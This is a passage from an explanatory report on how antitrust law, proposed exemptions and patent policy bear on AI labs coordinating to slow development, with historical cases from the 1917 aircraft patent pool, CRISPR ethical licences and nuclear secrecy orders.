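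Harm may be even harder to prove. The plaintiffs paid the same price as before, but claim that the models will improve more slowly than they would have under competition, which they call a "quality-adjusted overcharge". If the agreement made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5 per cent less, each subscriber would lose $12 a year, or $36 once damages were tripled. For ten million subscribers, the tripled damages would come to $360 million a year.

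But someone would have to estimate that 5 per cent. In a price-fixing case, economists can often compare the price with an earlier one or with prices in another region, but nobody can observe how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the alleged agreement. The plaintiffs concede that the slowdown had not yet affected any product when they sued, but argue that it had already changed the companies' incentives. The record-breaking models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November will make it harder to show that the alleged agreement held back the companies' products.

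The plaintiffs might point to the model OpenAI shelved in September and the training Anthropic delayed. The companies can answer that OpenAI acted on its own test results and Anthropic wanted time for its own safety work. Such a delay is lawful if each company decided alone, even if it hoped the others would follow.

The companies could probably try to slow down without permission if they made no agreement. One company could publicly slow down for its own reasons, and if the others watched and did the same, they might reach the slower of the two stable outcomes in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But they could not safely promise each other anything, choose a common speed or let a shared inspector check on them, so they would lack the verification that makes cheating unattractive in the repeated game.

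According to Levine's latest account of the case, dated 3 October, the plaintiffs had served all four companies, which had until 14 or 15 October to respond. The court had scheduled a first case conference for 23 December. No judge had ruled on any of the allegations or allowed the plaintiffs to represent other subscribers.

### The fight over an exemption

An antitrust exemption is a statute or official waiver that shields a defined kind of cooperation from antitrust liability. Amodei wrote that the government would not have to take part in the companies' talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman saw no need to wait for a waiver before beginning, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

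They may both be right, because they were talking about different things. A company can admit evaluators and publish more about its safety work without consulting a rival, so OpenAI could begin immediately. Common limits on progress would require rivals to agree, and even Amodei's waiver might not be enough for that, because permission to discuss limits does not necessarily cover an agreement to adopt them.

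U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had already introduced a broader bill in July, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information and assistance about certain serious AI risks, or when they agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks.

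The risks include theft of AI by China and three other countries, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, serious damage to critical infrastructure, and loss of human control over AI. The bill also covers recursive self-improvement that creates a substantial risk of any of these. A pause like the one Alaga and Schuett proposed would probably qualify, and even a cap on the rate of progress might.

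To qualify for the exemption, the companies would still have to notify the Justice Department in writing before they began a joint delay, and show in court that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. Only an insubstantial part of what they did could serve another purpose. Amodei hoped that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The subscribers' complaint already quotes that phrase, and any plaintiff trying to defeat the exemption would cite it as evidence of a commercial purpose.

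The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a joint delay that was likely to increase the covered risks overall, even if the companies had acted in good faith. Those risks include dangerous AI development by China, so an administration that believed a slowdown would give Chinese developers the lead could use the bill to challenge it in court.

The bill has weaknesses for the public. Companies would have to notify the government but would not need its approval, and the government would have to keep the notices secret, so people might not know that a slowdown was happening. Schiff's office lists price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets among the things that stay illegal, but in the bill's text that list limits only information sharing. Protection for joint delays depends instead on the exclusive-purpose test, perhaps because a joint delay itself limits what companies offer.

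An article in Just Security gives an example of how the exemption could help. An executive order asks companies to let the government examine new frontier models for 30 days before release. A company that volunteered 90 days would give its rivals a 60-day advantage, so several companies might want to offer 90 days together, but at present they would hesitate to discuss it. The article supports the bill, and its writers advised the bill's sponsors through the Law Reform Institute.

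Schiff and Banks also tried to put the idea into the annual defence bill through an amendment submitted on 13 July, which the Senate left on the table for possible later consideration (Congressional Record, 2026). The amendment would protect companies that exchange information or assistance to coordinate a delay, whereas the separate bill, introduced on 23 July, would expressly protect the agreement to delay. That difference could decide a case about an agreed cap. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) showed no recorded action on the separate bill since its introduction.

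The Trump administration was much less welcoming. In March, Ryan Baasch of the White House's National Economic Council had called it a "blessing" that at least five frontier laboratories kept overtaking each other, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Amodei wants to slow this leapfrogging. But in April, Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was open to "creative solutions", though he wanted to keep cracking down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

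Three days after Amodei's essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal view, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that request new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought they were asking for barriers against new competitors. The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the exemption they sought from Congress and federal regulators as broad, although Amodei's essay had asked for a narrow one.

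Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but an exemption that let the leading companies agree to slow down would give the companies behind them time to catch up, whereas an expensive licensing rule would keep new competitors out. The agreement would protect the leaders only if regulations also held back the companies that had not joined it. Congress could guard against this by refusing to let the members of an agreement write the rules for everyone else.

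### Guidance or a new law?

Many antitrust experts would rather have the agencies explain existing law than exempt AI companies from it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of experts in November whether AI companies needed special protection to coordinate a slower rollout of new abilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that agency guidance would be enough. One respondent said industries had long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the government should regulate frontier AI directly before anything went wrong. At least one was willing to consider an exemption for explicit coordination.

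An agency can issue guidance faster than Congress can pass a law, and can change it when the technology changes. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. A similar statement about AI safety would probably reassure the lawyers who now discourage researchers from warning a rival about a dangerous flaw.

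But guidance would not stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing. Even if the FTC had approved Amodei's plan in advance, the four subscribers could still have filed their case. The agencies also cannot overrule the Supreme Court. One of the Chamber's respondents preferred guidance to an exemption, but pointed out that the engineers' case may bar agencies and courts from weighing gains in safety against a loss of competition. If that reading is right, guidance could clarify the law on sharing threats and setting standards, but only Congress could make an agreed cap legally safe.

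Companies were still uncertain after the 2014 statement, so Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in 2015, with an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. The exemption is temporary. By June 2026, political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency had helped stall a long-term renewal, according to ArcaMax.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They agree that the companies need to talk about safety but think they can do so without an exemption. They propose a structure for these talks that could be used until Washington has better leadership.

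### Routes that already exist

Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm Vinson & Elkins, also thinks the companies have more room than the debate about a waiver suggests. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. American law has at least five that AI companies might use:

| Route | What it protects | What it does not protect |
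|---|---|---|
| Business review letter from the Justice Department, or advisory opinion from the FTC | Companies learn whether the agency currently intends to challenge their plan | Private and state lawsuits |
| Standards body | A 2004 law guarantees the body the rule of reason and, after notice, limits its liability to actual damages | The companies that take part |
| Cooperative research statutes of 1984 and 1993 | Joint research gets the rule of reason and, after notice, only actual damages | Most limits on members' other research |
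| Petitioning the government | Companies may jointly lobby for a law, even one that would hurt competitors | A private agreement to slow down in the meantime |
| Government-sponsored voluntary agreement | Companies have a defence in civil and criminal antitrust cases | Anything outside the approved agreement |

A business review letter would suit a detailed plan, such as a common test for biological risks. But it often takes months, which Just Security calls too slow for urgent problems. The agencies could promise quick answers on AI safety, as one of the Chamber's respondents suggested.

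The research statutes would help companies set up a joint laboratory to study how to control AI, because members who lost an antitrust case would owe only actual damages instead of triple damages. But Congress wrote the statutes to encourage research, and they generally exclude agreements that restrict members' research outside the joint project, such as a promise not to train a more powerful model.

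Lobbying has the firmest protection from antitrust law. The companies can jointly ask Congress for a mandatory limit on the speed of AI development, and the subscribers do not dispute this. Such a limit would make an agreement unnecessary and would also apply to American companies that had refused to join one. However, the companies cannot start slowing down together while they wait for Congress.

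A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act is probably the most promising route to a slowdown before Congress acts. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness. Officials then sponsor the agreement and supervise the companies' meetings, and the Attorney General must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose. The government used this procedure in 2020 to let competing companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. Such an agreement would give AI companies much stronger protection than a letter, and having officials at the meetings would make it harder for companies to present a commercial bargain as a safety measure.

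The White House accord of September 2026 does not exempt the companies from antitrust law, because official encouragement alone does not suspend it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their efforts to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this would not have given them immunity, because they had not used the procedure Congress had provided. AI companies that used the accord's meetings to agree on a slower pace would also risk antitrust liability.

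All five routes depend on American law, but the companies also sell in Europe. The European Union's main treaty forbids agreements that limit technical development, and the European Commission used this clause against the German carmakers. The ban also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. An agreement can escape the ban if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. Companies that agreed to slow technical progress would struggle to meet the first condition. They might still do better than in the United States, because the Commission's 2023 guidelines count some benefits to society, such as less pollution, when the product's own consumers share in them. AI's users would share in a lower risk of catastrophe,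 but nobody has tested this argument. An exemption from Congress would not bind the Commission, which can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

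## The Wright patents and the aircraft patent pool of 1917

Congress could also weaken a race by changing what the winner gets, which requires no agreement between competitors. A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years today, so a firm that comes second may earn nothing for the same work. The early American aircraft industry moved from a bitter patent fight to almost free sharing in 1917, and historians still argue about whether the patents or the sharing did more to slow the industry down.

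### Why a patent attracts too many firms

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled a race in which firms pay for research at the start and then wait for a breakthrough, which could come at any time. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. In a simple version with a one-off prize, each firm expects to earn

V × h / (r + H), minus its costs.

Here V is the prize, h is the firm's own rate of success, H is the combined rate of all the firms, and r is the discount rate, which measures how much less a prize is worth if it comes later. Suppose that V is 100, r is 0.1 a year and every firm has an h of 0.2 a year. Before costs, the race is worth:

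| Firms in the race | To each firm | To all firms together | Added by the last firm to enter | Average wait for the invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 5 years |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 13.3 | 2.5 years |
| 3 | 28.6 | 85.7 | 5.7 | 1.7 years |
| 4 | 22.2 | 88.9 | 3.2 | 1.25 years |
| 5 | 18.2 | 90.9 | 2.0 | 1 year |

The second firm expects to earn 40 but adds only 13.3, because the other 26.7 would have gone to the first firm anyway. *Distributional Competition* (2026) makes the general point that a firm values the full patent prize, while society gains only from getting the discovery sooner than it would have without that firm.

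If research costs each firm 20, four firms enter. Together they spend 80 to earn 88.9, a net gain of 8.9, whereas one firm alone would have made a net gain of 46.7. The basic case for using patent reform to slow the race is that a smaller prize attracts fewer firms. Cutting the prize from 100 to 40 would leave room for only one firm and raise the average wait from 15 months to five years.

The simple version assumes that each firm's effort is fixed and that firms learn nothing from each other. In Loury's full model, firms choose how much to spend, and each spends less when it has more rivals, though the invention still arrives sooner. *The Timing of Innovation* (Reinganum 1989) surveys later models in which firms pay as they go or change their effort during the race.

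Most importantly, it leaves out the effects on everyone outside the race. If an invention that earns its owner 100 is worth 300 to society, the second firm adds 40, twice its cost, so the competition is useful. If the invention is dangerous and people need time to prepare for it, even the first firm may develop it too quickly.

### The Wrights against Curtiss

Early aeroplanes tipped sideways easily. Orville and Wilbur Wright, who first flew in 1903, kept theirs level by twisting the two wings in opposite directions, an idea they got from watching buzzards. They received a patent in 1906. According to *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (Bittlingmayer, 1988), they claimed any system that moved the edges of the wings in opposite directions, including systems they had not built.

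Glenn Curtiss, a motorcycle builder and racer, used hinged flaps called ailerons instead. French aviators had already tried them, and Alexander Graham Bell, who was funding the experiments Curtiss worked on, suggested them. The Wrights sued Curtiss in 1909. By 1915 every aeroplane used ailerons, so a patent that covered them applied to the whole industry.

The courts mostly agreed with the Wrights, but Curtiss kept building. A judge ordered him to stop in January 1910, but a higher court suspended the order that June. When he lost in 1914, Henry Ford put him in touch with W. Benton Crisp, the lawyer who had helped Ford fight a similar patent on the car. Crisp had Curtiss slightly change how his flaps worked, which forced the Wright company to start a new case. Orville, whose brother had died, sold the company.

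Its successor, Wright-Martin, demanded $1,000 for each aeroplane and threatened to sue almost every manufacturer. Some paid, but others were reluctant to accept government orders, just as the United States was preparing to enter the First World War.

### A pool with the government at the table

The secretaries of war and the navy asked for a settlement in January 1917. By early March, Congress had given the military $1 million to buy the essential patents or take them by condemnation, the power governments use to take land for roads. A federal aviation committee then proposed a patent pool, in which several owners license their patents together on common terms. *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy* records that the committee offered a royalty of 1.25 per cent, although Wright-Martin wanted 5 per cent.

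The manufacturers resisted at first, but formed the pool on 24 July, according to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*. Crisp seems to have designed it, on the model of a cross-licence that carmakers had signed in 1915. Bittlingmayer sets out the terms:

- A member paid $1,000 to join and $200 for each aeroplane it built. Wright-Martin received $135 of this, Curtiss $40 and the pool $25.
- Payments to Wright-Martin and Curtiss would stop when their patents expired or when each had collected $2 million.
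- Members could use all of each other's other patents on aircraft structures, including future ones, without paying. Arbitrators could award a royalty for an unusually important invention.
- Engines and instruments stayed outside the pool.

Newspapers attacked the pool as an "aircraft trust", and the navy secretary again threatened condemnation, so the members soon halved the royalty. By 1933 the pool had paid out $4.36 million, of which the Wright and Curtiss companies received $2 million each and all other patent holders shared $360,000. An ordinary improvement to a wing or fuselage therefore earned its inventor nothing from rival manufacturers.

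In 1972 the Justice Department sued the pool's members for reducing competition in research, as it had sued the carmakers over their 1955 cross-licence. An official described the pool as "a sort of insurance arrangement against being out innovated by others". The members gave up the pool in a 1975 settlement.

### Did the Wrights ground American aviation?

For many years, scholars cited the Wrights as the classic example of inventors who used a patent to block an industry. Two economists claimed that the brothers held back innovation for nearly twenty years.

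Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that the hold-up never happened and that officials invented the story to get cheap aeroplanes. Their summary on Oxford University Press's blog, *How the US government invented and exploited the "patent troll" hold-up myth* (2014), traces the story to letters that officials wrote to persuade the president and Congress to let the government take the patents. Katznelson and Howells calculate that the pool cut the Wright royalty to about 1 per cent, at a time when Congress considered 5 per cent fair for a patent that belonged to an enemy.

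The legal scholar Jonathan Barnett went back to nearly all of their original sources. Barnett (2016), in *The Anti-Commons Revisited*, largely agrees with them, and his evidence is strong:

- At least 23 new aircraft makers started in 1909, 52 in 1910 and 64 in 1911, while the Wrights were suing Curtiss.
- Between 1909 and 1917, Curtiss sold 232 aircraft to the American military and the Wright company sold 26.
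- Under a 1910 law, as courts then read it, a patent holder could claim money from the government but could not stop its contractors from building aircraft. By 1917 the military was buying more than 90 per cent of American aircraft.
- From 1908 to 1913, Germany and France each spent $22 million on military aviation, and the United States spent $430,000.

The war alone can also explain the surge in production after the pool began. American factories built more than 14,000 aircraft in 1918 but only 263 in 1922, when the pool still existed but the war was over.

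Patent Progress's *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers' Patent* (2015) disputes one of Katznelson and Howells's main claims. The number of new makers did fall to 19 in 1914, the year the Wright company finally won in court. But it had been falling since 1912, before the judge's main ruling in February 1913, and new industries often lose their weaker firms after a few years of excitement. It is also hard to count the people who wanted to build aeroplanes but decided that a lawsuit was too likely. *Patent Wars Sidebar* notes that the growth Katznelson and Howells found before 1917 came in anticipation of war orders, so it reveals little about how the patent affected peacetime flying.

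The patent probably affected who made money from aeroplanes much more than how quickly aeroplanes improved. Katznelson and Howells are less convincing when they claim that the government invented the hold-up. Wright-Martin was demanding $1,000 an aeroplane, and an official who wanted cheaper aircraft could have sincerely believed that the patents were an obstacle. It is also not clear that government pressure was needed to bring the companies together, since Barnett reports that the Wright company tried to merge with Curtiss's in 1916 and dropped the idea for fear of antitrust law.

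The Wrights' experience is evidence against the hope that a powerful patent holder could restrain a whole industry. They had a broad patent and won in court, but their main competitor still outsold them by almost nine to one in military aircraft. Ford also launched the Model T while he was being sued for patent infringement. And a government that badly wants a technology can override the patent, as Congress was ready to do in 1917.

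### When designers lost their designs

The pool took away most of the reward for a patent, and the government took much of the rest after the war. Congress, worried about war profits, required competitive bidding for military aircraft orders. The firm that designed an aircraft received a small fee, and then any firm could bid to build it. Curtiss lost $180,000 designing a scout-bomber for the navy and offered to build the planes for $32,000 each, but the Glenn L. Martin Company won the order with a bid of $23,000 each.

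In 1926 Congress let the military give an aircraft's designer an exclusive contract to produce it. In *Spillover Effects of Intellectual Property Protection in the Interwar Aircraft Industry*, Hanlon and Jaworski (2019) compared the performance of American and foreign aircraft before and after the change. American airframes (the aircraft without its engines) had typically improved more slowly than foreign ones before 1926, and improved faster afterwards. American engines showed the opposite pattern, although the law on engines had not changed. Their explanation is that airframe makers could now charge more, which left less profit for engine makers.

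This is the best evidence from the case that shrinking a prize slows invention, but it is mainly evidence about bidding, because airframes improved quickly after 1926 even though the pool continued. Bittlingmayer also doubts that the pool did much to slow research. Members still had to sell aircraft, and their market shares could change quickly. Douglas had none of the American airlines' passenger fleet in 1932, 93 per cent of it in 1944 and 27 per cent in 1965. A company that could profit by selling a better aeroplane apparently had enough reason to design one even if its rivals could use the patents, but it lost that reason when a rival could also win the order.

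### Five ways to change the prize

A reform can change how many firms race to invent something and how quickly everyone else can use it. People usually want a medicine to be invented and made available quickly. But a reform that slows the race to develop a dangerous technology may be less attractive if it also spreads that technology.

| Reform | Would fewer firms race? | Would the invention spread faster? |
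|---|---|---|
| Narrower patents | Yes, though some would race for nearby inventions | Yes |
| A defence for independent invention | Yes | Yes, to firms that can invent it themselves |
| Prizes in place of patents | Only if the prize is smaller than the patent's value | Yes, if anyone may use the result |
| Patent buyouts | No, and a generous price would attract more | Yes |
| Pools | Yes, if they cover future patents cheaply | Yes, among members |

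A narrower Wright patent would have covered only twisted wings and left Curtiss free to use flaps. The reward for solving the problem of balance would have been smaller, so fewer people might have tried. Strong patents can also lead others to research alternatives. Barnett describes how Houdry, an oil-refining company, asked for such high royalties that some of its potential customers developed a competing process.

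A defence for independent invention would let a firm use anything it had worked out for itself, even if someone else had patented it first. Suppose the invention in the earlier example earns a single owner 10 a year, worth 100 in total, but competition between two owners cuts this to 3 a year each. In a race between two firms, each would expect 29.3 instead of 40. The advantage of coming first rather than second would fall from 100 to about 33, so a firm would have much less reason to skip a test to save a month. Courts would have to decide whether a firm had invented independently or copied, which is difficult when engineers change jobs.

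A prize gives its sponsor more control, because the sponsor can set the amount and refuse to pay for unsafe work. But a careless sponsor can still start a dangerous race. In 1919 a hotel owner, Raymond Orteig, offered $25,000 for the first non-stop flight between New York and Paris. Six men died trying to win the prize before Charles Lindbergh succeeded in 1927.

The economist Michael Kremer proposed patent buyouts in 1998. The government would hold an auction to find out what a patent was worth, pay the inventor that price plus a bonus, and let everyone use the invention free. Occasionally it would sell the patent to the highest bidder instead, so that bidders had a reason to bid honestly. Kremer wanted to encourage invention, and his scheme would be a poor way to slow a race. In the earlier example, four firms would still enter if the government paid 100, and nine would enter if it paid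 double that.

A patent pool, like the carmakers' cross-licence, weakens the race for the next invention only if it covers future patents. The aircraft pool covered them, but it also let any firm that joined use nearly everything its competitors could patent.

### How much of this applies to AI?

AI companies also race for a prize, but patents contribute little to it. A leading company earns money because customers prefer its model, and it stays ahead through secret methods, large numbers of chips and an early start on the next model. Curtiss wrote similarly about aircraft that it might be best "to let the patents go, and go after the business".

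The prize in the AI race also doesn't last. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates how fast a developer would lose its position if it stopped releasing models. At that rate, a company with 27 per cent of the market would lose half its share in about four months and have less than 4 per cent after a year. The winner in Loury's model can stop once it has the patent, but an AI company is in something closer to the perpetual race that Askell and colleagues described.

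In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) replace the single prize with profits that depend on how advanced each firm is compared with its rival. As in their model of pacing, a disaster would end both firms' profits. A firm keeps going as long as the percentage gain in profits from the next step exceeds the added risk of disaster. If a step would raise profits by 3 per cent and carry a 2 per cent chance of disaster, the firm takes it. If the gain were only 1 per cent, the firm would rather stop, provided that its rival stopped too. Anything that reduces the profit from being slightly ahead should therefore make firms stop sooner.

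Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a race for commercial leadership that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that arrives a year before a rival has two and a half times the rival's chance of winning the market.

| Situation | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
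|---|---|---|
| Four labs racing | 14.6 months | 81 per cent |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75 per cent |
| Three labs, with an early arrival half as decisive | 29 months | 49 per cent |
| Three labs, with no advantage from arriving early | 55 months | 12 per cent |
| One common speed for all three | 69 months | 6 per cent |

In Gan's model, each lab races harder when it has more competitors, while in Loury's model, each firm spends less. One reason for the difference is that Gan divides a fixed total danger among the labs, so each lab is responsible for a smaller share when there are more of them. If each extra lab adds its own danger instead, each lab may slow down a little, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

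The figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from an AI Futures Project scenario, then set the size of the advantage of arriving early so that three labs would race at that speed. The model therefore can't prove that competition for customers is what drives real companies. It does suggest that impatience and indifference to other people's risk alone would not explain such a fast race, and that shrinking the prize could matter a great deal.

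Patent reform would barely affect that prize. It could also make the race harder to monitor, because an inventor has to publish an invention to patent it. A company that expects little from a patent has more reason to keep its methods secret, and its rivals then find it harder to tell how far ahead it is.

In Gan's model, the closest equivalent to the aircraft pool would be for every lab to publish each new capabilities finding immediately. No lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the common speed. Gan lists three reasons why real open releases fall short of this: they come late, so the publisher keeps a head start; companies hold some research back; and foreign rivals can read whatever the companies publish. The aircraft makers had the last problem too, but a foreign firm that copied an American wing still had to build a factory, while anyone with enough chips can use a published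 training method straight away.

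## Patents used to restrict dangerous uses

A patent owner can refuse to license an invention, or license it only on certain conditions. Most owners use this power to make money, but a few biologists have used it to prevent uses they consider dangerous. This requires no new law or agreement between rivals.

### The Broad Institute's conditions

CRISPR is a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, which lets scientists disable, replace or insert a gene. The Broad Institute, a research centre linked to MIT and Harvard, owns many of the basic patents on it. Academic and non-profit researchers can use the technology free, but companies need a licence.

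In 2014 the Broad Institute gave the company Editas Medicine an exclusive licence to use CRISPR to treat and prevent human disease. Under the licence, Editas agreed not to edit human embryos, eggs or sperm for any purpose, and not to modify animal cells to create organs for transplant into people (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017, *The rise of the ethical license*).

The Broad licensed CRISPR to the seed company Monsanto in September 2016, under terms it offered to agricultural companies generally. Its chief business officer explained them publicly (Rozen, *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*). A company could develop crops that resist drought, for example, but could not use CRISPR to:

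- make gene drives, which spread a trait through a wild population;
- make sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year;
- modify tobacco, except for non-commercial research or to manufacture something other than tobacco products.

Gene drives are probably the most dangerous of these because they spread by themselves. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive cuts the matching chromosome and copies itself into the gap, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. A drive that never fails and does not harm its carriers grows from a share *q* of all copies of the gene to 1 − (1 − *q*)² in the next generation. Such a drive, starting at 1 per cent, reaches about 47 per cent after six generations and more than 99 per cent after nine.

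Someone could use a gene drive to wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria. But a single careless release could also alter a whole species, and a court could not reverse that by awarding damages afterwards.

### Esvelt's demand for openness

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, worked out the idea for a CRISPR gene drive in 2014, mostly on paper, and filed for a patent. A few months later, a California laboratory that had independently had the same idea used it to turn fruit flies yellow, with imperfect safety precautions. Esvelt worried about what would have happened if a fly had escaped.

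According to MIT Technology Review's *Stop "Gene Spills" Before They Happen* (2016), Kevin Esvelt, a co-inventor on Harvard's gene-drive patent application, proposed using patents to make university scientists disclose their plans before starting any gene-drive experiment. They would also have to follow safety procedures that he and other researchers had agreed on in 2015. Anyone who refused would have to work on something else. Esvelt was also talking to lawyers at Harvard and MIT about using those universities' basic CRISPR patents in the same way.

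Esvelt was trying to solve a racing problem in which biologists often hide their plans because they fear a rival will publish first. He said most would be willing to be open "so long as everyone else is too", which is the same conditional promise companies make in the repeated game. The patent owner would punish anyone who broke that promise.

Owners of American patents traditionally don't enforce them against basic research, although the law generally allows it. Jacob Sherkow, a law professor, thought that Esvelt could impose his conditions but might have to sue people first.

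Four years later, in a presentation for the European Parliament, Esvelt (2020) said that patents had kept gene drives entirely non-profit. But he was still asking for a registry where researchers would share their proposals before experiments and obtain the support of a local community. His patents had therefore probably not forced researchers to do this.

### Did the conditions change anything?

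There seems to be no public record of the Broad or Esvelt suing anyone for breaking these conditions. The licensees may have obeyed them, but they may also have had little interest in doing what the Broad prohibited. No company had sold sterile seeds, although the idea was decades old. A gene drive would also be an odd product for a seed company, because it spreads without anyone buying more of it.

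Licence conditions have little effect on someone who works in secret and never asks for a licence. The Broad Institute's *Institutional policies on IP licensing* stated in 2016 that its biomedical licences did not permit genetic changes that future generations would inherit. Two years later, He Jiankui made such changes to human embryos in China.

Other owners have adopted similar conditions. Profluent's proposed licence for its gene editor prohibits using it to make inheritable changes, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Profluent's OpenCRISPR-1*. The ban may discourage respectable companies, but there is little evidence that it has delayed any dangerous work.

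### Why a patent is a weak brake

Patents expire, and one that Esvelt filed in 2014 would last until about 2034. Guerrini and colleagues consider expiry an advantage, because the patent gives society time to decide on public rules without making a private restriction permanent. But a gene drive that could wipe out a species will be just as dangerous after the patent expires.

A patent also has no force in countries that did not grant it. People there can still read it, and the inventor must describe the invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it. A patent on a dangerous method may therefore spread the method to places where the owner cannot control it.

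Rival patent owners can make a restriction stronger or weaker. If a company needs permission from several owners, any one of them can insist on a condition. The Broad Institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture* describes how the Broad and the seed company Pioneer, which had its own CRISPR patents, offered a joint licence that kept the Broad's restrictions. But if each owner can supply a complete tool, companies can choose the one with the fewest conditions. They can also use one of several older gene editors for some of the same work as CRISPR.

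Finally, the patent owner has to be willing to lose money. Guerrini and colleagues acknowledge that a licence with ethical conditions is worth less to the buyer, so an institution that needs the income may leave the conditions out. Suing is also expensive, and an owner who wants only to stop a dangerous experiment may receive no money even if it wins.

### Should patent owners make the rules?

The Broad Institute is an unelected body. Smoking is extremely harmful, but tobacco is legal, and governments have debated and regulated it for decades. A patent owner with different views could use the same power to block a fertility treatment, or could describe a commercial restriction as an ethical one.

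Guerrini and colleagues reply that a patent owner can act quickly because it does not need many people to agree. The owner is often the inventor, who may be the first to see how others could misuse the invention. Courts can enforce a licence but not most professional guidelines, and a licence can set narrower conditions than a law. Guerrini and colleagues want private licences to work alongside public regulation rather than replace it, and want owners to publish their conditions and reasons.

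This defence is fairly convincing for gene drives, because the Broad was preventing something that might be irreversible while governments worked out what to do. It is less convincing for tobacco, because legislatures had had plenty of time to decide.

### Nuclear patents and secrecy orders

Governments have more authority than private owners to restrict an invention, and they have used patent law to do it. The physicist Leo Szilard applied for a British patent on a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, before anyone knew which element would sustain one. He feared that Germany might use the idea to build a bomb. An ordinary patent would have made the idea public, so in 1936 he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty, which kept it secret.

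Szilard's secrecy probably made little difference, because it hid only his own description of the idea and other people could still think of it. Chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938, and physicists in several countries soon realised that a chain reaction might be possible.

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress banned patents on inventions useful only for making bomb material or for atomic weapons. The government revoked existing patents of this kind and compensated their owners. In 1954 Congress allowed more private patents on civilian nuclear power but kept the ban for weapons.

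The ban removed a private reward for inventing better bombs, but it did not slow the arms race. The US government kept developing weapons itself, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. Control of uranium, plutonium and the factories that processed them probably mattered much more than control of patents.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers other technologies as well. If an agency head decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must keep the application secret and withhold the patent (Federal Register, 2026). A secrecy order lasts a year, but the government can keep renewing it. An inventor who publishes anyway risks a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

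The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024, up from 5,915 four years earlier. The government issued 356 new orders in 2024, nearly three times as many as in 2023. In February 2026, the patent attorney Steve Hansen put the latest total at 6,543 (Hansen, *Your patent sucks*). Only 18 of the orders from fiscal 2025 applied to private inventors with no government connection. The published totals do not show how many orders concern AI, although a Defense Department screening list from 2009 includes computers.

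Secrecy orders seem to reduce later work on an invention. Inventions that spend five years under an order receive about 45 per cent fewer citations on average, and their citations don't recover after the government lifts it. But the government uses these orders mainly to keep technology from other countries, and it can continue to develop the technology itself. An AI company can also avoid these orders by not applying for a patent.

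### Who owns the basic patents on AI?

The transformer may be AI's closest equivalent to CRISPR. This neural network design trains much faster than earlier ones that process text word by word, because it can process all the words at once. Most leading language models use some version of it. Google owns the patent *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), which should last until about 2038.

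In theory, Google could have licensed the transformer only to companies that took certain precautions. But its researchers had published the design in 2017, and OpenAI was using it before the Patent Office granted Google's patent. Google does not seem to have sued any frontier developer over it. If it had, its rivals would have had good reason to suspect that it wanted to slow them down for its own benefit.

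OpenAI had a reputation for keeping its methods secret instead of patenting them. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) found that this reputation was out of date. Eleven OpenAI patents and applications had appeared that year, and the company was asking for unusually fast approval.

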